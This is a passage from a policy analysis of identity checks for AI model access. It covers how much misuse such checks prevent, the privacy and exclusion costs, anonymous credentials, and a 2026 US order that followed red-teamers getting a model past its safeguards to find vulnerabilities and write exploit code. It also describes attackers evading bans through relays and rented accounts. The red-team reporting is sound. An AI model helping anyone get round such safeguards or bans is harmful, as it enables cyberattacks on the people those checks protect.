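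A ban also disrupts an attacker more the longer he takes to replace the account. Suppose monitoring catches him after two weeks each time. He has access almost continuously if he can open another account in minutes, and still has it two-thirds of the time if he needs a week to find a new identity. A relay that immediately switches him to another account removes that delay. Lasting bans therefore work best against repeat offenders who act alone and don't know where to buy an account.

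### Putting the five conditions together

A rough formula for the share of misuse that a check prevents is:

misuse prevented = share who would use a checked model × chance that the check stops them × share of those stopped who have no adequate substitute

How much misuse identity checks can prevent depends on three factors. The first is whether anyone controls access to the model. The second is whether the identity is real, belongs to the person using the model, and helps prevent misuse once known. The third is whether people who are blocked can switch to another model or tool.

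Suppose 80% of would-be offenders would try to use a model that requires an identity check, the check stops 70% of them, and 80% of the people it stops have no adequate substitute. The check would prevent about 45% of the misuse (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8). If only 10% of the people it stops have no adequate substitute, it would prevent less than 6%. Even a perfect check would then prevent only 8%, so better document scanners would prevent very little additional misuse.

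The table applies the formula to four kinds of offender. All the inputs are illustrative guesses, chosen to fit the evidence in earlier sections.

| Offender | Would use a checked model | Check stops them | Have no substitute | Misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner acting on impulse | 80% | 70% | 80% | 45% |
| Criminal attacking poorly defended companies | 80% | 70% | 10% | 6% |
| Gang that needs a restricted model for a hard target | 100% | 60% | 90% | 54% |
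| State agency | 50% | 20% | 20% | 2% |

Identity checks are well suited to stopping beginners, because a delay may make them give up and they are more likely to worry about having their name on file. But 45% may be too high for them, since running a mid-sized open-weight model at home no longer takes much skill. The gang's 54% will fall once a downloadable model can do the same job. Perhaps only 10% of such gangs will then lack a substitute, which would lower the figure to 6%.

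Much of the effect in these examples could come from monitoring. For example, a check could reach 70% if the ID requirement stopped 40% of offenders at enrolment and monitoring caught half of the rest in time (1 − 0.6 × 0.5). For beginners, monitoring alone would then prevent 32% of the misuse, the ID requirement alone 26%, and the two together 45%. A company that already monitors its users would gain only 13 percentage points by adding the ID requirement. In practice it might gain somewhat more, because verified identities help it link accounts and enforce bans.

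The formula also gives every offender equal weight, however much harm each one does. For example, 900 beginners might each do one unit of harm, while 100 professional criminals might each do 50. A check that prevents 45% of the beginners' misuse and 5.6% of the professionals' would then stop about 41% of the offenders but only 12% of the harm. The balance might be different for biological weapons, since one beginner with the right help could conceivably do enormous damage.

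The formula also simplifies by counting a substitute as either working or not, so it leaves out the benefit of a check that pushes an attacker to a worse model.

### What AI companies have published

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published figures comparing misuse before and after identity verification. Anthropic does report how many accounts it bans: 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (a later version of its transparency page). According to the article *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, the company's figure for the second half of 2025 was 1.45 million.

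The number of bans fell by more than a third and then doubled before Anthropic started asking selected users for ID in 2026, so a similar change afterwards would be weak evidence of the checks' effect. Bans can rise because there is more abuse or because the company has become better at finding it, and they include people banned only for living in an unsupported country.

A company could run an experiment to learn more about how much misuse ID checks prevent. It could take accounts with similar warning signs, ask a random half of the users for ID, and compare how much serious misuse it later traced to each half, including misuse through new accounts. It would still not see what users who left did with other models.

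## What does linking a name to AI use cost in privacy?

Honest users lose some privacy when they go through an identity check, whether or not it stops anyone else's misuse. Once a company has seen someone's passport, it can connect that person's name with everything they have asked its models, and thieves, courts or governments may later get hold of both. Cryptographers have worked out how to prove a fact such as "I hold this licence" without giving a name, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't accept digital IDs for their identity checks.

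### What the companies keep, and for how long

When a Claude user takes an identity check, Persona keeps the photos of their ID and face. Anthropic doesn't copy the photos to its own systems, but its staff can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. The data also include the ID number, date of birth and result of the check, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Users whom Anthropic suspects of being under 18 verify their age through another firm, Yoti, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*.

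Persona can add information that the user never uploaded. Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026) lists credit bureaus, mobile operators, utility companies, government registries and social media among its possible sources, and marital status among the details it may collect. How much it collects depends on the checks its client orders. Persona says it doesn't sell the data or train AI on it. The client decides how long to keep an ID, and Persona tells users who request deletion that some records may have to be kept for legal reasons.

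| Record | Held by | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Face scans, for any client | Persona | Three years after the user's last contact |
| Verification data of OpenAI users | Persona | One year, according to Persona's chief executive |
| Verification data of Claude users | Persona | No published period, so Persona's three-year limit applies to face scans |
| A Claude chat that the user deletes | Anthropic | 30 days |
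| A Claude chat flagged as breaking the rules | Anthropic | Two years |
| The safety score of a flagged chat | Anthropic | Seven years |

The last three rows come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer accounts. Legal duties can extend any of these periods. Anthropic asks some people for an ID because it has flagged their accounts, so it may keep chats longest for the same users whose names it verifies. If its filter wrongly flags a student's question about malware, the resulting score could be kept four years longer than the scan of her face.

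Anthropic faces a proposed class action over its failure to publish how long it keeps IDs and selfies. *Anthropic Hit With BIPA Suit Over Facial Data Disclosures* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses it of breaking Illinois law by scanning faces without disclosing this period in writing. The plaintiff says he had to upload his driving licence to get his account back and that Anthropic then photographed him through his device's camera, according to the Russian trade site Sostav. The law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, so 10,000 violations would cost at least $10 million. Persona's terms ask US users to give up the right to join class actions, including some against its clients, which may make such cases harder to bring.

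Large customers have had more success in limiting what AI companies keep. When Anthropic launched its most capable models in June 2026, it required prompts and answers to be stored for at least 30 days, even for customers whose contracts normally bar it from storing any. It dropped the rule within three months after businesses objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI had just announced a system to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts. Such systems protect confidential work, but if they keep no history, they will have difficulty detecting an attacker who spreads a task over several weeks.

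### What the reports about Persona established

On 16 February 2026, three security researchers reported finding 2,456 files of Persona's code on an open server. Persona's director of security confirmed the exposure in *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026). He said that the files were a more readable version of code that every visitor's browser already downloads, and that the server was a test system with no customer data. Nobody has published evidence to the contrary. The Next Web later wrote that Persona "data" had been found there, which readers could wrongly take to mean that users' documents had leaked.

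Fortune (2026) reported that the code contained 269 kinds of check that Persona can run, including searches for negative news and facial comparison against watchlists. Persona later told Malwarebytes that no client uses all of them.

Public records of security certificates show that Persona had run a server called "openai-watchlistdb" since November 2023, about 17 months before OpenAI introduced ID checks for developers. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, explained the server in emails to one of the researchers, celeste (2026), who published them in *the watchers, pt. 2*. He wrote that it compares names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists, and that companies often screen unverified profiles this way. OpenAI therefore seems to have been screening some users by name long before it asked for ID.

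| Claim | What is known |
|---|---|
| Persona exposed its program code | Persona confirms it |
| Users' documents leaked | Persona denies it, and no evidence has appeared |
| OpenAI users' names went through sanctions screening | Persona confirms it |
| The screening also compared their faces with those of politicians | Persona denies it, but outsiders can't inspect the system |
| Persona sent OpenAI users' data to FinCEN | Persona denies it, and the code shows only that the platform can file such reports |

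The claim about FinCEN spread widely, including through DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies*. Song replied that only financial institutions use that feature, with their own filing credentials. celeste points out that his written denials are on the record but unverified. He had not explained whether the police can get data about people who were screened and rejected, or whether users learn which checks Persona runs on them.

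Song also revealed that more than 99% of matches against watchlists and lists of politicians are false, and that 20 entries cause over 40% of the false matches. People who share a name with one of those entries may therefore be wrongly flagged repeatedly.

### Why chats reveal more than bank records

A bank's records might show that a customer paid a clinic, while a chatbot's might show what she was afraid of before she went, what she hadn't told her husband and the letter she drafted to her employer afterwards. People also paste in contracts, medical results and unfinished code. They ask about things they will never do, such as a novelist whose questions about poisons can look much like those of someone planning to use them.

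The privacy a user loses to an identity check depends on what the company already knows about her. Someone who pays with a credit card has usually given her name, so the check mainly adds her face, her document number and more certainty that the name is real. Someone with a free account and a throwaway email address loses much more privacy, because the check can link her name to her earlier conversations as well as later ones.

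For businesses, the prompts may be more sensitive than the names. The Cato Institute warns that logs of customers' security work would be a searchable record of which firms have weaknesses and where. An attacker who broke into the AI company could use it as a list of targets. US banks must keep certain records for five years, and Cato fears that regulators would push AI companies to keep records for a similar period.

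Removing names from the logs protects users only partly, because people identify themselves in what they type. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people with her surname. Chats are generally longer than searches and contain more such clues.

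### Courts and police

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled that bank customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in their bank's records about them. Courts have not settled how far that reasoning extends to chatbot conversations. Federal law on stored communications lets agencies demand a user's name, address and payment details with a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires US police to get a warrant for the conversations themselves. Police can also have OpenAI preserve data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek legal authority. OpenAI promises to tell users before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids telling them or the case is exceptional, such as an emergency.

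Passport photos and face scans are not on the federal list of what a subpoena can obtain from such companies, so the police would probably need a court order for them. The police could also ask Persona, which says it may disclose face scans in response to a court's warrant or subpoena.

Government requests to OpenAI have risen quickly:

| Period | Account data | Conversations | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
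| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The latest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and the others from its earlier reports. The total grew elevenfold in 18 months, though it is still very small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for conversations, which affected 84 accounts. Anthropic received 22 requests for data in the same half-year and provided data in nine cases. Anthropic reports secret national security demands separately, after a year's delay and in broad ranges, with between 0 and 99 reported for 2024.

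Police sometimes use a prompt to find the person who wrote it. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known US warrant for OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. The suspected administrator of child abuse websites had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts, though investigators could identify him largely by other means. A verified name would make such a search much easier. That would help in cases like this one, but a government could use the same method to find someone who had asked for help with a leaflet criticising it.

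Civil lawsuits can affect many more people at once. In May 2025 a judge hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's general duty to keep them ended that September, but the court later made it hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Few of the people who wrote them had anything to do with the dispute. OpenAI also has a procedure for lawyers who want a particular user's data in a civil case (OpenAI, 2026), which could be a divorce or a dispute with an employer.

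A user can't assume that a chat with an AI model about a legal problem is protected like a conversation with a lawyer. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged.

### Stolen identity documents

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an attacker had got into a customer service contractor's systems, and that photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs might have been exposed. Users had sent the photos to appeal decisions about their age. Such appeals require storing the documents where staff can view them.

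Three months earlier, hackers had taken about 13,000 selfies and ID photos from Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated. Tea had told users that it deleted verification selfies after review, but it had kept these in an old archive. Users can't see whether a company has deleted their data as promised, and often find out only after a breach.

A much larger case is still unproven. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach* that a service on the dark web claimed to hold more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licence records. The verification company IDScan now faces four proposed class actions over the alleged breach. If the claim is true, the thieves have material for passing other companies' identity checks, and victims can't change their faces as they could a password or a licence.

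The number of people a breach can expose depends largely on how long the verification firm keeps their files. If a firm checks a million people a year at a steady rate and keeps each file for three years, a single breach can expose 3 million people. Keeping files for one year lowers that to 1 million, and deleting them after a day lowers it to about 2,700.

Fast deletion makes some kinds of abuse harder to detect. A company that has deleted a selfie can't notice the same face on a second account. It could still stop people from reusing a passport, without keeping the passport photo, by storing a code computed from the passport number and a secret key. A thief who took the codes but not the key couldn't work out the passport numbers.

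### Do people ask less when they feel watched?

When people avoid something lawful because they fear being watched, researchers call it a chilling effect. The best-known evidence is Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), which compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US internet surveillance. Views dropped suddenly by about 20% to 30%, depending on the method of measurement, and then kept falling. Traffic to articles on less sensitive topics didn't show the same pattern.

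Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined Google searches around the same date in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They asked people to rate how likely each of several hundred search terms was to get someone into trouble or embarrass them. In the United States, searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 5% relative to the others. In other countries, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms, including some about health.

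Neither study was an experiment, so interest in terrorism might have changed for other reasons. Their estimates of the effect also differ a lot. Surveys give higher figures. In Penney's survey of more than 1,200 US internet users, 62% said government monitoring would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics online. But respondents may overestimate how much they would change their behaviour.

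From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of two Korean services, Nate and Cyworld. The country's Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012, finding that it restricted free speech without clearly reducing illegal posts and had pushed users towards foreign websites.

These findings make a chilling effect on AI users plausible, but they don't establish its size. An identity check might have a stronger effect than a news story, because each user experiences it personally. The effect could also be weaker, because most chatbot users are already logged in and may value the help they get more than a Wikipedia article. Users might also keep asking but hide details, for instance by describing their own illness as a friend's, and get worse advice. No published study appears to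 have measured how an identity check changes what people ask a chatbot.

The people who stop asking could be harmless. Most readers of Wikipedia's terrorism articles were presumably students, journalists or just curious. Cato expects that some security researchers, academics and journalists would move to foreign or open-weight models if their use were logged. That would protect their privacy, but the company they left could no longer see what they were doing.

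### How to prove a fact without giving a name

An AI company often needs to know only one thing about a user, for example that she is an adult or is qualified to test security systems. A photo of her passport reveals far more. A digital credential can let her prove that one fact without revealing the rest. An issuer, such as a government or licensing body, confirms facts about her and signs them digitally. The user, called the holder, keeps the signed credential in an app called a wallet. The verifier, here the AI company, asks for proof and checks it with the issuer's public key, without having to contact the issuer.

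Selective disclosure means the holder reveals some facts and hides the others. In a common method, the issuer combines each fact with a random number and turns the result into a hash, a short code that nobody can practically reverse. The issuer then signs the list of hashes. To show that she has a licence, the holder reveals that fact and its random number. The verifier recomputes the hash and checks that it is on the signed list. Without the random numbers, a verifier could discover a hidden date of birth by hashing every possible date, fewer than 40,000 for people under 100, and seeing which one matched.

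Even with this method, the signature and hashes are the same each time, so two companies that compared records could tell that they had dealt with the same person. Wallets can reduce the problem by using a fresh copy of the credential each time, but the issuer could still recognise the copies if it worked with the companies.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a classic example, someone proves that she knows a secret exponent. Suppose, using unrealistically small numbers, that her secret is 7. Everyone knows that 2 raised to the power of her secret leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, but only she knows the secret.

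1. She picks a random number, say 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. She calculates 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Subtracting multiples of 11 doesn't change the remainders in this example, so she sends 4.
4. The verifier checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder. Both leave 16, so it accepts.

The random 5 hides the secret in her answer. An impostor who didn't know the secret could prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges. With the enormous numbers that real systems use, he would have practically no chance, and the verifier couldn't work out the secret either. A credential needs a similar but more complicated proof, which shows that the holder knows a valid signature from a particular issuer on a licence that hasn't expired.

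In 2024, Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, with each issuer giving a person only one. The credentials rely on a separate pseudonym for each service, an idea the cryptographer David Chaum had proposed for organisations in 1985. The holder's wallet can compute each pseudonym from her secret and the service's name, so she keeps one pseudonym at OpenAI and an unrelated one at Anthropic.

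#### A security tester applies for access

Some places already license security testers. Singapore, for instance, requires a licence to sell penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. Suppose a licensed tester wants a model that can write exploits, and both her licensing body and the AI company support anonymous credentials.

The licensing body checks her identity and qualifications once. It then signs a credential containing her name, licence type and expiry date, along with a secret that her phone generated and the body never sees. When she applies to the AI company, it asks for proof of a current testing licence and sends a new random number, so nobody can reuse an old proof. Her phone shows her the request, and she approves it with her fingerprint.

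The wallet then proves that the licensing body signed her credential, that it is for penetration testing, that it hasn't expired or been revoked, and that her pseudonym comes from the secret in it. The AI company gives that pseudonym access to the tool. It doesn't learn her name, face, age or licence number. If she uses the tool to attack a business without permission, the AI company can ban the pseudonym, and she can't make another from the same credential.

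She might still be easy to identify. If only 200 people hold that licence, the proof narrows her down to one of them. Her payment card carries her name, her internet address suggests where she is, and her prompts may mention her client. The credential keeps her passport and face out of another company's files, but it doesn't make the rest of her account anonymous.

### The European wallet

The European Union is building the largest system of this sort. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. In early December 2026 that deadline was weeks away, and Germany had planned its launch for January 2027. The wallets must support selective disclosure, and services must accept pseudonyms unless the law requires them to identify the user. Companies must also register what data they intend to request, which should discourage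 them from asking for more than they need.

The EU regulation encourages but doesn't require member states to use zero-knowledge proofs. The EU's technical design relied on signed hashes. In 2024 a group of well-known cryptographers warned that this would let issuers and companies trace people, and recommended anonymous credentials instead. In 2025 Google published free software that creates zero-knowledge proofs from existing kinds of credentials, which could make the switch easier.

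Banks and some other businesses will have to accept the wallets by about the end of 2027, as will very large online platforms if a user asks. AI companies outside these groups can continue to refuse them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't accept digital IDs. That may make sense for a picture of a licence on a phone screen, but not for a signed credential, which is far harder to forge than a plastic card. Accepting wallets could therefore improve privacy and security.

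### What anonymous credentials can't do

People can lend a credential, just as they can rent out their passport and face. A wallet can tie the credential to a chip in the owner's phone, but the owner can hand over the phone or approve somebody else's login for a fee. An AI company that never saw the owner's face has no earlier photo to compare with a new selfie. Limiting each person to one pseudonym still helps, because a broker needs a new recruit after every ban, but recruits in Indonesia cost only a dollar or two.

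Pseudonyms also weaken bans. A person banned by OpenAI would have an unrelated pseudonym at Anthropic, so the two companies couldn't share a list of banned users, which Feldman and colleagues want hosts of biological models to do. A single pseudonym for both companies would solve this but also let them track her across both. If the issuer gives people a new secret when they replace a lost phone, a banned user can also report her phone lost and return under a new pseudonym.

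Police would have less information for identifying users if AI companies knew them only by pseudonyms. Of the requests OpenAI received in the first half of 2026, 28 concerned emergencies, where someone's life may depend on finding a user quickly. With only a pseudonym, OpenAI could still hand over an internet address or payment details, but perhaps no name. Some systems let users attach their names in encrypted form, which only a separate authority can unlock, ideally with a court's approval. This would give investigators a verified name in serious cases without giving it to the AI company. But whoever holds the key could abuse it or lose it to hackers, and a government could pass a law allowing itself to unlock names more freely.

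Issuers also gain power, because a body that can revoke a tester's credential can end her access to every service that relies on it, whether for misconduct or in retaliation for criticism. If each AI company has to ask the issuer whether a credential is still valid, the issuer also learns where she uses it. Companies can avoid this by checking a published list of revoked credentials. Adler and colleagues suggested having several issuers so that none becomes too powerful, but someone who gets a credential from each can then open several accounts.

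These weaknesses matter more for tools that can break into well-defended networks than for ordinary accounts, where the main aim is to stop one person from opening many of them. For those tools, an AI company has good reason to require a named organisation it can phone. The applicants are few, and they usually act for an employer rather than ask about their private lives.

None of this affects people who use downloaded models. All of them, including criminals, already have more privacy than a zero-knowledge proof could give them on OpenAI's services.

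## Which legitimate users are shut out?

Identity checks and access rules keep out some people who have a good reason to use a powerful model. Some have no document that the company accepts, or have a genuine one that the software rejects. Others are excluded because of where they live or who owns the firm they work for. Some do serious work in security or biology but have no employer to confirm it.

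### People without the right document

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*. That is down from 850 million in 2021. More than half are children whose births nobody registered. Claude's users must be at least 18, so its ID checks could exclude at most roughly 400 million of these people, many of whom probably couldn't use Claude anyway. In many developing countries, about 41% of adults without ID say they can't buy a SIM card.

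Adults without ID are concentrated in a few places. About 80% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa have ID, but in nine countries fewer than 70% do. In Niger, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to have ID. Biometric Update reports that the most common obstacles are the cost of getting an ID and travelling to collect it. ID checks will exclude more of these people as they get online.

For now, the checks probably affect more people with the wrong kind of ID than people with none. Anthropic accepts physical, undamaged photo IDs from "most countries". It refuses student cards, employee badges and temporary paper IDs, so someone whose new driving licence is still in the post may have to wait. A refugee with an expired passport may be unable to renew it without approaching the government she fled. Accepting digital credentials would help some of these people, but the World Bank estimates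 that 2.9 billion people had no access to a digital ID for online transactions in 2024.

### Genuine people whom the software rejects

In the US government test described earlier, four of the five commercial products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of participants. Fatima and colleagues also examined whether the products rejected some groups more often, using participants' self-reported age, sex, race and skin tone. They resampled the results 1,000 times to estimate how far a group's rejection rate could differ from a product's average by chance.

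The product that rejected 15.8% of people overall wrongly rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants and of those with the darkest skin, and 21.3% was the highest rate that chance could explain for a group. Another product rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than chance could explain. Two of the five products showed no significant differences between groups.

That doesn't prove that those two treat everyone equally. For the most accurate product, any rate between 6% and 15% counted as consistent with chance, so one group could have failed more than twice as often as another without the test detecting it. The darkest skin group had only 576 participants, which made its rate less certain. Three other products came close to the upper limit for that group. The results also leave out people who gave up partway, who may have had more trouble than those who finished.

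NIST has run much larger tests, but only of face matching. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. Wrongful rejection rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and the group with the highest rate varied with the algorithm and the photos. Asian and American Indian people had the highest rates in good police photos, while in poorer photos from border crossings the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people.

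Lighting explains part of this. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that a camera can underexpose dark skin in poor light and overexpose fair skin in strong light. A selfie taken at home is probably more like a hurried border photo than a police photo taken under standard lighting.

Face matching has improved a lot since 2019. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) lists the main remaining causes of error as very poor photos, ageing over many years, children's faces and injuries. A user with an old passport photo or a recent facial injury may still have trouble.

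The liveness check adds its own errors, and their rate can depend on the user's phone. In near-darkness, one system that Howard and colleagues tested wrongly rejected 25% of people using an iPhone 14 but only 1% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22.

Grother and colleagues point out that a second attempt can usually correct a wrongful rejection. If a user has a 15% chance of failing each attempt and the attempts are independent, her chance of failing three times in a row is about 0.3%. But she normally has the same face, phone and passport photo each time, and if one of those caused the first failure, trying again may not help.

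#### When an honest user resembles a banned one

In NIST's 2019 test, the rate of false matches, in which the software takes two people for the same person, varied far more between groups, often by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With high-quality photos, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, although several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. Women had more false matches than men.

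A false match would harm an honest user if the company compared each new selfie with those of banned users to stop them from returning. In an ordinary check, a false match helps an impostor and doesn't harm honest users. Suppose the company has banned 10,000 people from a new user's region, and the software wrongly matches two people from that region once in a million comparisons. The new user then has about a 1% chance of being wrongly matched with at least one banned user. For a group whose false-match rate is ten times higher, the chance is nearly 10%.

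The lasting bans that make identity checks attractive could fall unfairly on some groups. Companies can reduce the problem by choosing their software carefully, since NIST found no detectable difference in false matches between groups for some of the most accurate search algorithms. They could also have a person review each match before refusing anyone.

### The wrong country or the wrong owner

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries where they offer their services. Anthropic's list leaves out mainland China and Russia, where almost a fifth of the world's people live. Most of the professors, students and programmers whom Qian found buying Claude through relays are legitimate users shut out in this way. They want Claude for ordinary work, and Anthropic would presumably accept many of them if they lived elsewhere.

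Anthropic's stated rule for individuals depends on where they create an account, so a French engineer who opens one while working in Shanghai breaks the rule, and a Chinese engineer who opens one in Paris does not. An ID check is a poor way to enforce this rule because a passport shows its holder's citizenship, not where they live. Anthropic may have confused the two when it suspended the account of the Russian citizen in New Zealand.

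Anthropic's ownership rule also affects people in supported countries. A programmer in Singapore can't use Claude for her job if a Chinese company owns more than half of her employer. The rule applies whatever her nationality and whether the firm makes accounting software or drones, even though the Chinese government's power to demand data from the owner is a bigger worry at some firms than at others.

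### The nationality order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Their report reached the US government.

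On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required an export licence before any foreign person could have access. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

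#### Why Anthropic couldn't pick out the foreigners

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address shows roughly where a device is, unless the user disguises it with a VPN, and a billing address shows where a cardholder receives mail. Neither reveals citizenship, since more than 20 million people in the United States are not citizens and millions of Americans live abroad.

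Anthropic's existing ID check would not have solved this. It accepts driving licences, which US states also issue to foreigners. A passport shows citizenship, but about half of Americans don't have one. US export rules also generally treat permanent residents like citizens. If the order followed those rules, an Indian passport would not have shown whether its holder was allowed access, and Anthropic would also have had to ask for a residence card.

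Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If all of them had sent in documents, even the best product in the government test would have wrongly rejected tens of millions at first.

Many people also use Claude without an account. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents that send requests to Anthropic's models. If a hospital has built Claude into its records software, Anthropic can identify the hospital but can't tell whether the nurse using the software is Canadian. To comply, the hospital and thousands of other businesses would have had to simultaneously establish the nationality of every employee and contractor who could access the model, then block or reroute requests from foreign nationals.

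#### How access came back

On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, so an Indian engineer at an approved power company could now use Mythos 5, the less restricted model. An American working alone still couldn't use the safer model.

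The department fully lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Instead of introducing a nationality check, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards. MeriTalk reports that the decision followed several weeks of talks about such measures. The concern was what the model would do for any user, so a better filter addressed it more directly than checking users' nationality.

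The filter also inconveniences legitimate users. Anthropic admits that the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, users get a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Almost everyone can put up with that, whereas the order would have cut off foreigners completely, even if Anthropic had been able to identify them.

The order probably kept little from attackers. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could try to repeat the tests.

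The order's legal basis was also uncertain. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated access to a model as an export, and its published advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014 supported the opposite view. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

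The government took a similar approach with OpenAI that month, asking it to limit GPT‑5.6 at first to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That avoided having to check nationality, but everyone else, including Americans, had to wait.

### People with nobody to vouch for them

Trusted access programmes favour approved organisations, which are easier to judge than individuals. An independent researcher who makes a living reporting flaws to software companies may be as skilled as their own staff. OpenAI can confirm her name from her passport, but not whether she has permission to attack a particular system.

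A small firm can apply as an organisation, but it may look suspicious because it resembles a front company set up by an intelligence service. A two-person security consultancy founded last year, for example, has few clients and no reputation. Reviewers who refuse every such firm will keep out more real start-ups than front companies. But if they accept a website and a registration number as proof, a patient attacker can get approved by supplying both.

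Open-source developers often do this work without an employer or a company of their own. A volunteer may maintain code that thousands of businesses depend on, while the project is not a legal entity and so has no registration number. Her best evidence of legitimacy is her public record of contributions, which is useful but not conclusive. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many versions of Linux. The person who planted it had spent about two years making helpful contributions under the name Jia Tan, until the project's overworked maintainer trusted him with control of releases.

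In biology, the plan by Feldman and colleagues would require scientists without an institution to find a sponsor. They include retired scientists, people between jobs and members of community laboratories. A sponsor would gain little, and its own researchers could lose their access if an outsider misused the model, so the safest policy for a university would be to refuse outsiders. Scientists in poor countries might also have trouble getting access if the company running the model had never heard of their institution, even if the institution was willing to vouch for them.

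### What happened when banks avoided risky customers

De-risking is when banks cut off whole groups of customers instead of managing the risk of each one. According to the law firm Orrick's (2023) summary of a US Treasury strategy, it most often affects small and medium-sized money transfer businesses, which many immigrants use to send money home. Charities working in dangerous countries are also often cut off.

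In a speech on that strategy, the US Treasury (2023) named profitability as the main reason. The law firm Davis Polk objects that this plays down the government's own role. Both can be right, because a bank that earns $1,000 a year from an honest money transfer business would lose money if it spent $3,000 a year monitoring that business to satisfy regulators. Thomson Reuters reports that banks also told the Treasury they tend to avoid customers from a country or group that might get them into trouble with regulators or the police.

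The Financial Services Consumer Panel, a British advisory body, reports that in 2014 New Zealand's Kiwibank decided to drop all money transfer firms that didn't fit its appetite for risk and to take on no new ones of that kind.

De-risking can also cut off whole countries. Banks make many payments abroad through correspondent banks, which handle payments for banks elsewhere. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondents had fallen by 20% since 2011 and that almost every country had lost some, according to Central Banking's *BIS research finds 20% drop in active correspondent banks*. Fear of financial crime is only one possible cause, since some of these links were unprofitable.

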